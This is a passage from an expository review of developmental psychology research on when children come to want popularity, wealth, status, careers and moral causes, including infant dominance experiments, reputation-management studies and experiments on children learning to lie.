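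Chaplin later compared richer and poorer children. *Best gift for impoverished teens?*, a summary by the University of Illinois at Chicago, reports that the two groups had similar views on money and possessions at eight to ten. From eleven to thirteen the poorer children were more materialistic, and the gap lasted at least until sixteen or seventeen. The researchers attributed the gap to the poorer teenagers' lower self-esteem. The timing also fits the ladder studies, in which children's placements of their families start to match their parents' income at about ten. A poor child is unlikely to feel worse about being poor, or want money to make up for it, until she realizes that her family has less than others. Nobody has shown that individual children realize this before they become more materialistic, but researchers could check by giving the same children both the ladder task and the materialism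 task every year.

### Popularity against everything else

For a paper published in 2010, Kathryn LaFontana and Antonius Cillessen gave 1,013 participants, from first-graders to college seniors, dilemmas in which they had to choose between becoming more popular and one other priority: friendship, personal achievement, following rules, helping others or romance. For example, a girl might have to decide whether to drop an old friend whom the popular girls dislike.

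Participants prioritized popularity more as they moved through childhood, most in early adolescence, and less after that. In early adolescence especially, they tended to put improving their status ahead of the other aims. Boys prioritized status more than girls did, and ethnic-majority pupils more than minority pupils.

A forced choice is better evidence of a goal than a wish is, because the participant says she would give something up to get what she wants. But this depends on everyone understanding the options in the same way. A six-year-old may think that a popular girl is one with lots of friends, in which case a choice between popularity and friendship won't make much sense to her. The early part of the curve could therefore reflect children learning what popularity is as well as coming to want it, as the concept-gated account would predict.

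That account explains the decline less well. Twenty-year-olds still know what popularity is, so they must have stopped caring about it for some other reason. They may have found other things to care about, or they may have left school, where the same few hundred people see and rank one another every day. On the mixed account, a young man who no longer minds what his classmates think might want to be the best-paid graduate of his year as much as he once wanted to be popular. LaFontana and Cillessen's dilemmas wouldn't detect this, because they covered only popularity among peers. Their oldest participants had also all gone to college, and people who reach college may have put achievement ahead of popularity all along.

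Children seem to be most materialistic at about the age when they prioritize popularity most. That would make sense if young teenagers want the right trainers mainly because their classmates will notice them. Puberty or the move to a larger school could also increase both without either causing the other.

Ha, Mayeux and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive effects of prioritizing popularity in early adolescence*, measured how popular 288 Dutch fourteen-year-olds were and how much they wanted to be popular, and found that the two were distinct. Some popular teenagers don't care much about popularity, and some who care a great deal aren't popular. How popularity related to the teenagers' behaviour also depended on how much they cared about being popular.

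### Choosing a job and ruling out jobs

In *Occupational Choice* (1951), the economist Eli Ginzberg and three colleagues proposed one of the earliest detailed theories of how career goals develop. They based it on interviews, mostly with boys and young men from well-off families, and divided the process into three periods. In the fantasy period, up to about eleven, a child believes he can become whatever he wants and doesn't consider ability, training or openings. In the tentative period, from about eleven to seventeen, he first considers what interests him, then what he is good at, and then what he thinks is worth doing. In the realistic period, he compares all this with the jobs that exist, tries some of them and settles on one.

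In Ginzberg's account, a six-year-old boy who wants to be a pilot and a twenty-year-old man who wants to be one have different kinds of goal. We can't tell from the periods he describes whether the first wish helped produce the second, and he expected people to drop most of their childhood choices.

Linda Gottfredson, an American sociologist, argued in 1981 that children narrow down their choice of job mainly by ruling jobs out, a process she called circumscription. Between three and five, they sort people by size and power and come to see that jobs are what big people do. They stop saying that they want to be a princess or a rabbit. From about six to eight, they rule out jobs that they think are for the other sex. From nine to thirteen, they notice that jobs differ in prestige, and they reject those that would embarrass their families or seem too difficult to be worth trying for. They start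 to ask which of the remaining jobs suit their own interests and personality only at about fourteen.

Children thus apply the criteria in the order they can understand them. A girl needs little abstract thought to see that most of the nurses she has met are women, but she has to know much more to see that people look up to a judge more than to a bailiff. In this respect Gottfredson's theory is a version of the concept-gated account, but in it new concepts mostly take goals away. A seven-year-old boy who likes looking after babies may rule out nursing long before he could ask whether it would suit him. He may never reconsider it, because children seldom return to a job they have ruled out unless something prompts them.

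Tests of the theory best support its claims about sex, although the ages it gives look too late. In a 1988 study of New Zealand children, Henderson, Hesketh and Tuffin found that sex affected job preferences before the age of six. For *Drawing the Future* (2018), the British charity Education and Employers collected drawings of future jobs from more than 20,000 children aged seven to eleven, most of them in the UK. Over four times as many boys as girls wanted to be engineers. About a fifth of the children drew a sportsman or sportswoman, the most popular choice. That fits Ginzberg's fantasy period, since hardly any of them will play sport for a living, but Gottfredson's theory can also explain it, because star athletes have high prestige.

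The largest set of data on teenagers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which tests fifteen-year-olds around the world every few years and asks what job they expect to have at about thirty. Its report *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation* (2025) uses 2022 answers from some 690,000 students in about 80 countries. Roughly two in five had no clear answer, a larger share than in earlier rounds. The rest named much the same jobs as students had in 2000, although the jobs that employers need to fill have changed. An earlier OECD report, *Dream Jobs?* (2020), found that 53 per cent of girls and 47 per cent of boys who named a job chose one of just ten.

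Ginzberg's theory predicts that many fifteen-year-olds will be undecided and know little about the demand for workers, since his realistic period starts two years later. But his stages can't explain why uncertainty has increased, because the students in each round were the same age. Something in their schools, the economy or what they had heard about future jobs must have changed.

Fifteen-year-olds may favor the same few jobs because those are the ones they have heard of. This explanation is simpler than Gottfredson's, in which children cross off one occupation after another until only doctor, teacher and a few others are left. A girl who has never heard of actuaries hasn't ruled out becoming one. To test Gottfredson's theory properly, researchers would have to ask the same children every year which job they want, which jobs they would refuse, and why. The OECD's results do agree with Gottfredson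 about the effect of background. Among students with similar test scores, those from poorer families are less likely to plan on a university degree, as we would expect if they had learned to see some careers as out of reach.

The OECD also asked fifteen-year-olds what they expected to be, whereas the primary school children drew what they would like to be. A student may reasonably expect to get only her second choice, so some of the apparent growth in realism between primary school and fifteen could come from this change in the question.

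### Refusing meat and building wells

The wish studies suggest that few children under ten care most about other people's welfare. But asking children for their one greatest wish can miss commitments they already act on. In 2010, Karen Hussar and Paul Harris published a study of children with one such commitment, six- to ten-year-olds who had decided not to eat meat although their families ate it. Hussar and Harris compared these children with vegetarian children from vegetarian families and with children who ate meat.

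Hussar and Harris asked vegetarian children why they didn't eat meat. Those who had made the decision themselves talked about animal suffering, while those from vegetarian families more often mentioned religion or family habits. The independent vegetarians can't have been copying their parents, and they kept to their decision at meals where everyone else was eating meat. This is much better evidence of a goal than a wish written down in a classroom.

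It is also hard to reconcile with Piaget and Inhelder's view that children's social feelings are all about particular people. A seven-year-old who won't eat any chicken cares about chickens she has never met. To do so, she needs to know only that meat comes from animals and that killing hurts them, which doesn't take formal operations. If she was already upset when animals got hurt, learning where meat comes from would have given that feeling a new object, as in the mixed account.

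However, these children didn't condemn other people for eating meat unless those people had promised not to. So they had made a personal moral commitment but, as far as the study shows, did not have the goal of changing how society treats animals. That goal would require seeing meat-eating as a social practice that people could end, as well as a personal choice. Hussar and Harris chose the children because they were unusual, so their study can't be used to estimate how common such early commitments are or how long they last.

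The Stanford psychologist William Damon has studied adolescents who do take up causes. He uses "purpose" to mean a lasting intention to achieve something that matters both to the person and to the world beyond them. In *The Path to Purpose* (2008), he reported on surveys and interviews with young people from about age twelve into their twenties. About a fifth had found a purpose and were acting on it. About a quarter were dreamers, who had ideas about what they would like to achieve but had done little about them. Slightly more were dabblers, who had tried several worthwhile activities without committing to any. The rest showed no interest in a purpose.

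Damon's categories distinguish wishing for something from having it as a goal, which a wish survey does not. A dreamer and a purposeful teenager might both say their greatest wish is to end hunger, but only the purposeful teenager has it as a goal.

Ryan Hreljac, a Canadian and one of the purposeful young people Damon describes, was six when he heard from his teacher that people in Africa were dying for lack of clean water and that 70 dollars would pay for a well. He earned the money by doing chores, then learned that a well cost about 2,000 dollars, and kept raising money until he had enough. This meets even a strict definition of a goal, since he kept the aim and changed the means when he learned the higher price. At six he probably understood something quite concrete, that some people had no water and a well would give them some. Damon found him because he had gone on to start a foundation.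 Other six-year-olds may have done chores for a well that year and then lost interest, and a study that starts from successful young adults would miss them.

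## Experiments on early preferences for status, wealth and money

Surveys that ask children about their greatest wish leave out the first few years of life, because children must be able to talk to answer. Experimenters study younger children by timing how long they look at something, offering them a choice of two puppets, or leaving them alone with another child's stickers. Babies respond to size and victory before they can speak. This seems to support the gradual account, though how strongly depends on what exactly the babies are doing.

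Suppose a two-year-old sees a big boy take the swing from a smaller one. If she expects the big boy to get the swing next time too, she has noticed his standing. If she would rather play with him than with the smaller boy, she prefers him. She is pursuing standing of her own only if she wants other children to give up the swing to her and acts to bring that about. People often do one of these without the others. For example, a person can predict which of two dogs will get a bone without liking that dog or wanting the bone.

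Pursuit is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. The best evidence would be a child who gives up something she likes in order to improve her position, and who tries another way when the first one fails.

### The bigger block

Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so researchers can show a baby two endings to the same story and time how long she watches each. Thomsen and colleagues (2011) did this in *Big and Mighty* with cartoons of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The babies first saw each block cross a platform alone, in opposite directions. Then both blocks set off at once, met in the middle and kept bumping into each other. In one ending the small block bowed down and moved out of the way, and in the other the large block did. Babies aged 11 to 16 months looked at the final picture for an average of 20 seconds when the large block had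 given way and 12 seconds when the small one had.

Babies might look longer when a large block bows simply because it makes a bigger movement. So the researchers showed other babies a block bowing alone on the platform, a block bowing behind the other's back, and faceless blocks gliding past each other. The block's size made no reliable difference to how long these babies looked. The babies who saw a conflict seem to have expected the larger block to win it, and not just to stay upright.

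Thomsen and colleagues concluded that this expectation emerges between eight and ten months of age. In their second experiment, babies of 12 to 13 months looked for 29 seconds when the large block gave way and 18 seconds when the small one did. Eight-month-olds showed no such difference. Ten-month-olds looked for 21.7 seconds when the large block gave way and 14.4 seconds when the small one did. But there were only 16 babies in that group, and the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, so the age of ten months is approximate.

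Babies also take allies into account when predicting who will win a conflict. In an experiment described in *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships*, babies aged 9 to 12 months watched a conflict between two characters from different groups of three, while only one character's allies could see it. They expected that character to win. When a group of three faced a group of two and none of the allies could see, the babies had no expectation, so they weren't relying on group size alone. Older children use less obvious signs of rank. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* reviews studies in which three-year-olds judged rank by who made the decisions, and five- and six-year-olds judged it by people's posture and where they looked.

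These experiments show only that babies notice dominance. They matter to the concept-gated account because a child who seeks dominance has to expect others to give way, and babies expect one block to give way to another at about a year old. *Preferring the Mighty to the Meek* (Thomas, Abramyan and colleagues, 2016) also cites evidence that babies who learn that A outranks B and B outranks C expect A to outrank C. If that counts as an idea of a whole rank order, children have most of the concepts that seeking dominance requires long before anyone would call them ambitious. A defender of the account would then do better to argue that babies don't yet place themselves in the order than that they have no idea of one.

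### Winners and bullies

To find out whether toddlers like the winner of the conflict, Thomas and colleagues acted it out with two small clay puppets in a children's museum. They then fixed identical puppets to a board, 75 centimetres apart, and asked the child, "Which one do you like?" The experimenter holding the board didn't know which puppet had won and kept her eyes on the middle, while the parents closed their eyes. Of 22 children aged 21 to 31 months, 18 reached for the winner.

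The winner had also moved last, gone further and reached the other side, and toddlers might have preferred it for any of these reasons. So the researchers repeated the show without a conflict. One puppet stopped and bowed down of its own accord, and the other then walked past it. This time 11 of 21 children chose the puppet that finished crossing, close to the half expected by chance.

*Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments. According to UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019), 20 of 23 toddlers chose the winner when the other puppet gave way, but when the winner knocked the other puppet over, 18 of 22 chose the one that had been knocked down. The winner reached its goal in both versions, so the toddlers' preference depended on whether the other puppet gave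 way or was forced aside.

Younger babies instead preferred puppets that gave way. At 10 to 16 months, UC Irvine reports, 24 of 30 chose the puppet that had moved aside, and 15 of 17 chose the one that had let go of a rattle in a tug-of-war. *Infants Choose Those Who Defer in Conflicts* notes that in many species, low-ranking animals keep away from high-ranking ones to avoid being attacked. Babies may be similarly cautious. If so, a liking for winners appears only between about 16 and 21 months, well after babies can predict who will win.

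Toddlers' preference for winners may also depend on how researchers measure it. In *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces*, toddlers looked longer at faces that adults find less dominant, and the researchers suggest that the dominant faces may have seemed threatening. They treat a longer look as a sign of liking, whereas the experiments with blocks treat it as a sign of surprise. Both interpretations are plausible, but babies can't explain why they looked longer.

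Choosing a puppet is easier to interpret than looking, but the samples are small and each child usually chooses once. Thomas and colleagues also left out 8 of the 30 toddlers in their first experiment, mostly because they took neither puppet or both. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a much larger replication by many laboratories, tested a related earlier finding that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it down, and found evidence against it. The replication concerned kindness rather than rank, so it doesn't refute the results on winners, but it is a good reason to repeat those experiments on the same scale.

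If toddlers do prefer winners, the reason is still unclear. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a child might want a powerful ally, or might expect someone of high rank to guide and protect her, as her parents do. They also point out that children can be fascinated by things that scare them a little. The puppets were much smaller than the children, they add, and the children might have kept away from a winner their own size. *Toddlers prefer winners*, an account from Aarhus BSS, part of the university where Thomsen also worked, describes the preference as a wish to affiliate with the winner. A toddler could prefer winners for any of these reasons without wanting to win herself.

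### Somebody is watching

Part of wanting prestige is caring what other people think of you. In 2018, Sara Valencia Botto and Philippe Rochat published experiments on this with children aged 14 to 24 months. In one, an adult showed the child two remote controls that worked a toy robot, and reacted to one with delight and to the other as if something had gone wrong. The adult then let the child play, sometimes watching and sometimes turning away to read a magazine. Children pressed the approved remote more while the adult was watching, and the other one more while she was reading. When the adult had reacted in the same way to both remotes, this difference largely disappeared.

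Unlike the toddlers choosing puppets, these children were trying to change their own situation. They changed their behaviour to suit the audience, so this is probably a simple kind of pursuit, though their goal is less clear. A toddler might want the adult to think well of her, or she might only want to avoid another "uh-oh", without caring what the adult thinks.

Five-year-olds give better evidence. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave children a sheet with places for five stickers but only four stickers. A fifth lay on a second sheet, meant for a child who would come later. Children took it in 24 per cent of cases when alone and 4 per cent when an unfamiliar child sat nearby. In another version, children received a spare sticker, which they could keep or leave for the next player. They left it in 28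 per cent of cases when watched and 11 per cent when alone, although this difference could more easily be due to chance.

The watched children behaved well even though it meant leaving their sheets unfinished. Engelmann and colleagues used another child as the observer to rule out fear of adult authority. But the observers were nearly six on average, about a year older than the children they watched, and an adult was due back in the room within a minute or so, so some children may have been thinking about who would tell on them. That would still be a concern with what others know, but it needn't involve wanting their respect.

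Lying is harder to explain by obedience. *Being honest won't pay* describes an experiment in which children of about five divided stickers between themselves and an anonymous child, keeping more than half. When another child later asked how many they had given away, they exaggerated. They wanted to seem generous without giving up more stickers. Children's honesty also depends on which reputation they think they have. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, those who hear that others think well of them cheat less in a guessing game, while three- to five-year-olds who hear that others think they are clever lie more.

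Children try to manage their reputations years before they can explain doing so. *Early Reputation Management* reports that in interviews children first talk about their reputations at around eight, although even three-year-olds are more generous after seeing a picture of eyes. Five-year-olds lie to look generous, but children don't begin to predict that other people will lie for the same reason until about seven. They resemble Howard's burger eater, who pursues a kind of thing that he has no concept of. This supports the gradual account, at least for prestige, because children seem to have much of the desire before they can reason about it.

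Engelmann and colleagues found no such concern in chimpanzees. Fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope that either gave food to a low-ranking female or took it out of her reach. When a high-ranking male was watching, they took the food away in 20 per cent of cases and gave it in 34 per cent. When he wasn't, the figures were 23 and 36 per cent. The researchers had thought the chimpanzees might steal more in front of the male, to show off their power. Chimpanzees compete fiercely for rank, so an animal can apparently seek dominance without trying to look generous or honest. A child's interest in dominance may therefore begin separately from her interest in prestige.

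### The woman with more toys

Experiments on infants' preferences for wealth use possessions because infants don't understand money. King and colleagues describe a study by Eason and colleagues (2024), in which infants aged 14 to 18 months saw one person with many toys or cookies and another with few. Each person then offered an opaque container, and the infants tended to reach for the one from the person who had owned more. They had clearly noticed and remembered the difference, but this doesn't establish that they preferred the richer person, because they may just have expected that person to have more to offer.

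Eason and colleagues found other signs that infants preferred the better-supplied person. The infants looked more towards her when they heard "she is good!" than when they heard "she is bad!", and they were more willing to help her. But liking someone who has plenty of toys could begin in much the same way as liking coins that buy sweets, without the infant wanting to own more than other people do.

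In *Children Use Wealth Cues to Evaluate Others*, Shutts, Brey and colleagues (2016) found that four- and five-year-olds preferred children pictured with signs of wealth to children pictured with signs of poverty. In a second study, children aged four to six also used possessions to guess who was more competent and more popular. So by about five, children connect wealth with being well regarded. Wealth could then become attractive to a child who already wants people to like her, as the mixed account predicts. This would be several years before the age at which Chaplin and John think children understand possessions as signs of status.

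Enright and colleagues (2020) found that five- and six-year-olds gave more to richer people than to poorer ones, while three- and four-year-olds did not. But *Group Norms Influence Children's Expectations About Status Based on Wealth and Popularity* describes four- and five-year-olds who wanted the child with more toys as a friend and then gave more toys to the child with fewer. Children can apparently think that a child with many toys would make a good friend and that a child with few needs toys more. Giving to richer people leaves the giver with less, so it is a way of pursuing wealth only if she hopes to get something back, and none of these experiments measured that hope.

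The preference for the rich also weakens with age. Yang and Dunham (2022) introduced children to made-up groups that differed in wealth. Four- and five-year-olds liked the wealthier group more and thought its members were cleverer and nicer. Nine- to twelve-year-olds liked the groups about equally and thought the poorer group was nicer.

Liking for the rich fades in late childhood, at roughly the age when children start to put more possessions in their collages and give more priority to popularity. This timing is a problem for the view that the wish to be rich grows out of liking rich people. A gradualist could answer that older children still prefer the rich but have learned not to say so. King and colleagues report that adults often favour the rich on tests of automatic associations but not when asked directly. If the nine-year-olds were hiding their preference, a test of that kind should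 reveal it. It would be worth giving the same children both this test and direct questions over several years.

King and colleagues mention an experiment that bears more directly on the child's own position. Researchers put children into arbitrary groups and gave some groups more than others. Children in the richer groups favoured their own group more strongly. They may have enjoyed being better off, or just liked the group that brought them more things. Children might want to keep an advantage before they start trying to gain one, but the experiment didn't test this, because it measured liking and gave the children nothing to work for.

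### Coins, discs and poker chips

In a famous 1947 experiment on children and money, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman asked ten-year-olds to turn a knob until a circle of light was the same size as a coin in their hand. Other children did the same with cardboard discs. The children overestimated the size of the coins but hardly that of the discs, and poor children overestimated the coins more than rich children did. Bruner and Goodman concluded that value and need affect perception, so a poor child sees a larger quarter because she wants it more.

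Later researchers only partly confirmed this. In 1949 Launor Carter and Kermit Schooler found no reliable difference between rich and poor children's estimates of coin size when the coins were in front of them, although poorer children did remember coins as larger. Henri Tajfel offered a different explanation in 1957. Bigger coins are generally worth more, so people who use size to tell coins apart may exaggerate the differences between them. A child could do that because she knows what the coins are worth, however little she wants them. The original experiment therefore shows that children notice the value of coins, but its only evidence about desire is the comparison between rich and poor children, which is its least reliable part.

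Agata Gasiorowska and colleagues (2016) had Polish children aged three to six handle either money or other objects, such as buttons, before doing another task. Those who had handled money worked harder but were less helpful and less generous. The researchers argued that even young children tacitly connect money with trading rather than with friendship, and reported that how much the children liked money didn't explain the effect.

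If this is right, coins change how children act at an age when many of them think any coin will buy anything. But the idea came from research on adults that has not held up well. Kathleen Vohs, who also worked on the Polish experiments, reported in 2006 that reminders of money make adults more self-reliant and less helpful. In 2014, a project covering 36 samples and more than 6,000 people failed to reproduce a related effect on political attitudes. A review of 246 experiments by Paul Lodder and colleagues (2019) found that money reminders had much smaller effects when researchers had registered their plans in advance. Handling real coins is a stronger reminder than seeing a faint picture of banknotes, so the children's results could still be sound. For now, the results are weak evidence that young children notice money, and they don't show that children pursue it, because nobody offered them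 any for their work.

Chimpanzees can act much as if they were pursuing money without any concept of it. In experiments published in 1936, John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes, and then to lift a weight to earn the chips. They learned to prefer a blue chip worth two grapes to a white one worth one, and to reject brass chips that could not be exchanged for food. When Wolfe put two chimpanzees together, they competed for chips and sometimes begged for them. John Cowles reported a year later that chimpanzees would solve new problems for tokens even when they had to collect a pile of them before exchanging any for food.

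To do all this, the chimpanzees needed only to know which chips worked in the machine. The chips were conditioned reinforcers, and as far as these experiments show, the animals were pursuing grapes. They didn't have to understand that anyone would accept a chip because somebody else would accept it later. Earning, saving and telling denominations apart therefore can't prove that a five-year-old wants money as money. A better test would be whether she accepts an unfamiliar token that she has never bought anything with, after seeing one stranger take it from another.

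### Tidy shapes and strict parents

Researchers have studied the origins of political goals indirectly, by looking for ways of thinking in small children that go along with political views in adults. Guidetti, Carraro and Castelli (2017), in *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions*, tested 106 Italian children aged four to six and gave their parents two questionnaires. One measured right-wing authoritarianism, which includes valuing obedience and convention. The other measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others.

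The children sorted pictures on a computer, pressing one key for both happy faces and neatly arranged shapes, and then one key for both happy faces and jumbled shapes. A child who is quicker with the first pairing presumably prefers order. This preference was stronger in children whose fathers scored high on social dominance. In another task, the children matched lines by length, then saw a wrong answer that most children their age had supposedly given. Children with more authoritarian mothers switched to the wrong answer more often, while those whose fathers scored higher on social dominance switched less often. Children of more authoritarian mothers were also quicker to attend to frightening cartoon characters.

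Guidetti and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Reifen Tagar and colleagues tested which adults three- and four-year-olds believed about the names of objects. Children whose parents valued authority and conformity paid more attention to whether an adult behaved conventionally and had status.

At most, these results show a preference for tidy shapes and a readiness to go along with others, which might later make some causes more appealing. They don't show children noticing, preferring or pursuing anything political, and even the more limited conclusion is uncertain. Guidetti and colleagues tested four measures of the children against four parental scores, and 4 of the 16 relationships were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. They advise extreme caution. In the task with shapes, the order of the pairings affected the children's scores more than their fathers'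 views did. Parents also pass on both genes and opinions, and a study that tests each child once can't separate their effects.

### Liking the powerful and wanting power

A gradualist can arrange the stronger findings in a plausible order. At about one, babies expect the bigger character to get its way. At two, children like characters who get their way, and they behave differently when someone is watching. At five, they give up a sticker to avoid looking like a thief, and they think children with nice things are popular. The gradualist could see ambition for status as the next small step.

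The weak point is the step from liking the winner to wanting to win. A toddler who picks the dominant puppet may want a strong friend because she doesn't want to fight for the toy herself. Similarly, adults who adore a king rarely plan to replace him. The gradualist could reply that children imitate people they like, so a girl who admires the winner will start to act like the winner and discover the advantages. That may well happen, since Thomas and colleagues note that nursery children who win contested toys tend to be popular playmates and that other children copy them. But a child could copy a dominant friend's games and haircut without trying to outrank anybody.

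The preference for winners also doesn't easily explain why people differ. Nearly all the toddlers chose the winner, but adults vary widely in how much they want power. If everyone starts with the same preference, something else must turn it into ambition in some people and devotion in others, perhaps temperament or what they learn about the ranks open to them. A gradualist who accepts this holds a view that is hard to distinguish from the mixed account.

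Concern for reputation is a better candidate for the early motive, because the child is trying to affect how others see her. But the existing experiments can't show that it leads to adult status-seeking. Engelmann and colleagues tested each child either alone or with an observer, so they know that five-year-olds on average behave better when watched, but not which children cared most about their reputation. To predict anything about a particular child, researchers would have to test her many times in both situations and then follow up in adolescence.

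Researchers could also offer children power directly. In a game where everyone must make way for whoever wears a crown, a child could trade some of her stickers to wear it, or the same number to sit next to the wearer. If toddlers mostly chose the seat, their liking for winners would look like a search for allies. A child who kept choosing the crown, and tried to persuade the others to give it to her when her stickers ran out, would be pursuing status even by a strict definition. Repeating the game every year and asking her what the crown means would show whether she began to want it before or after she understood that it put her above the others.

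## Training, work experience and puberty as tests of cause

Growing children change in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a new goal. Even if researchers ran the crown game every year and found that most children began to want the crown soon after learning that it put them above the others, they wouldn't know that this knowledge caused the desire. Between eight and thirteen, a girl learns what profit is, moves to a bigger school and starts puberty. Her experience of money changes too. King and colleagues report that American children typically start getting an allowance in elementary school, and that most American adults say they were earning something by early adolescence. If she wants to be rich at thirteen and didn't at eight, any of these changes could be the reason.

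To test whether learning a concept, working or going through puberty causes children to acquire goals defined over abstract concepts, researchers have to change one of the three and hold the others constant. They can pick children of the same age at random and teach them a concept. They can't send children out to work or bring on puberty early, but some children already work at nine, and some start puberty years before their classmates, so researchers can compare them with other children their age. These comparisons are less reliable than random assignment, since children who work also differ from other children in other ways.

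### Teaching three-year-olds to deceive

Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, so psychologists expected deception to depend on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and desires, and that their beliefs can be false. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this in China (*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, 2015). Each child chose a favourite sticker, which she could keep only if she won ten candies in a game. She hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were shut. The experimenter then asked where it was and took whichever cup she pointed to, so she lost the candy if she told the truth.

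Ding and colleagues continued with 42 children, all about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds. They randomly assigned the children to training in theory of mind or to a control group that did tasks about physical concepts and quantities. Both groups had six sessions, held every other day. In one theory-of-mind exercise, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a child saw a pencil box, said what she thought was in it and then found that it didn't contain pencils. The trainer asked what somebody else would think was inside, and taught her that this person would probably still expect pencils.

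When the children played the game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied in about six rounds out of ten and the others in fewer than two, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015). The difference was still there a month later. Because the children were randomly assigned to their training, differences in age or upbringing are unlikely to explain it.

So learning a concept can make a new behaviour possible, just as it makes new goals possible on the concept-gated account. But the children already wanted the candy before the training. They had chosen the sticker it would earn them, and they were dismayed when the experimenter won. They had no way to keep the candy until the training gave them one, which they then used.

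A trained child has a new goal, which is to make the experimenter believe the candy is under the wrong cup. But she may want this only to get the candy, much as a five-year-old wants a coin only to get sweets. If she kept trying to fool the experimenter when there was nothing to win, she would have come to want to deceive people for its own sake. Ding's game always had a prize, so it couldn't test this. Guo (2022), in *The Motivation Behind Early Deception*, notes that psychologists have identified abilities that help children to deceive, but that what motivates their first lies remains an open question.

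It is also unclear which part of the training worked. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children's later lying depended on whether they understood that people can want different things and that someone who hasn't seen a thing may not know about it, but not on whether they understood false beliefs, which the pencil box was meant to teach. Perhaps all a child has to understand is that the experimenter doesn't know where the candy is. She also has to stop herself from pointing to it, and self-control predicted lying too.

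### Learning to lie without lessons

Children can also work out for themselves how to deceive. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (2018), children slightly under three played a similar game, ten rounds a day for ten days, without training. At first they showed little or no ability to deceive, but by the tenth day most were deceiving systematically. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better* reports that the fastest group discovered deception almost overnight, while the slowest group was lying in only 41 per cent of rounds at the end.

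Losing candy seems to have given these children a reason to look for another answer, and what they already understood seems to have helped them find it. A gradualist could attribute their learning to the losses alone, since they lost a candy with every honest answer and the value of pointing to the right cup should have fallen. But all the children started with this experience, and the fastest group had scored higher on tests of theory of mind and self-control. The game probably taught Ding's children something as well. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, point out that both of Ding's groups lied increasingly often over six days of testing after the training, although the trained children still lied more.

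Most estimates put children's first lies at two or three, so some children must have started before the age at which Ding tested them. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, tested whether 252 children of two and a half would peek when an adult had told them not to. About a third peeked, and 27 per cent of those lied about it, or fewer than one in ten of all the children. But 40 per cent of those who hadn't peeked said they had, so false confessions were more than twice as common as false denials. A child who confesses to something she didn't do isn't protecting herself, and the researchers concluded that lies at this age are probably spontaneous rather than deliberate.

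Parents report deception much earlier. In *The early deception survey (EDS)*, Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026) found that parents described 16 kinds of deception in children under four, the earliest at eight months. Interviews with the parents of 750 children, reported by PhillyVoice, suggest that about a quarter of babies are beginning to understand deception at ten months and half at seventeen. A father who sees his baby hide a biscuit behind her back may think she plans to mislead him, but she may only have learned that he takes biscuits he can see. If hiding things counts as deception, children deceive long before they pass any test of false belief, and Ding's training taught them a new form of something they already did.

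Gao and colleagues tried a similar experiment with a kinder motive. They gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. They kept 66 children who had told the truth, and trained about half of them for four weeks with stories about misunderstandings, jokes and bluffs. Two weeks later, the trained children were more likely than the others to tell a polite lie, but six months after the training the difference had disappeared. The training may again have helped children act on a wish they already had, since sparing the giver's feelings requires working out what would hurt them. It may also have simply taught them that adults expect thanks.

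### Children who trade

Many children from poor families work in markets because their families need them to, not to learn economics. In 1983 the psychologist Gustav Jahoda published a study of Zimbabwean schoolchildren aged nine to eleven, many of whom helped their families buy and sell. These children understood profit earlier than European children, who usually understand it only after about age ten. Jahoda attributed this to their experience of trading.

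In a study published in 1988, Geoffrey Saxe compared boys of ten to twelve who sold sweets in the streets of Recife, Brazil, with children who didn't sell. A seller bought a box from a wholesaler and had to choose a price that would cover the cost and leave a profit, while inflation kept changing both the cost and the price. Saxe asked the children whether they would make more by selling one lollipop for 200 cruzeiros or three for 500. Selling them singly is better, because three then bring in 600. Sellers were much better at working this out and explaining it, although the other children had no trouble recognising the banknotes.

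Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied far more children in Indian markets for a 2025 paper. MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* describes how researchers posed as customers in Kolkata. One might ask a child for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilo and 1.4 kilos of onions at 15, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to add this up to 37 rupees and give back 163. The 201 children got sums like this right 95 to 98 per cent of the time by their second try. On a standard school test, only 32 per cent of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number.

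Schoolchildren in Delhi who didn't work had the opposite difficulty. Given little time and no paper, 10 per cent of them solved a market problem, against 85 per cent of the working children. The schoolchildren did better on written division and subtraction, by 59 to 45 per cent. Learning about money in one place may therefore be of little use to a child in another.

If understanding profit makes children want to get rich, children who trade by age nine should want this earlier than children who have never sold anything. The researchers studied what the children knew and could calculate, and none of the three studies compared how much traders and other children wanted money. Saxe did write about goals, but he meant the smaller aims that come up during work. A young seller whose mother sets the price may aim only to sell everything in the box. An older one who sets the price himself has to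 aim for a margin, which requires some idea of cost.

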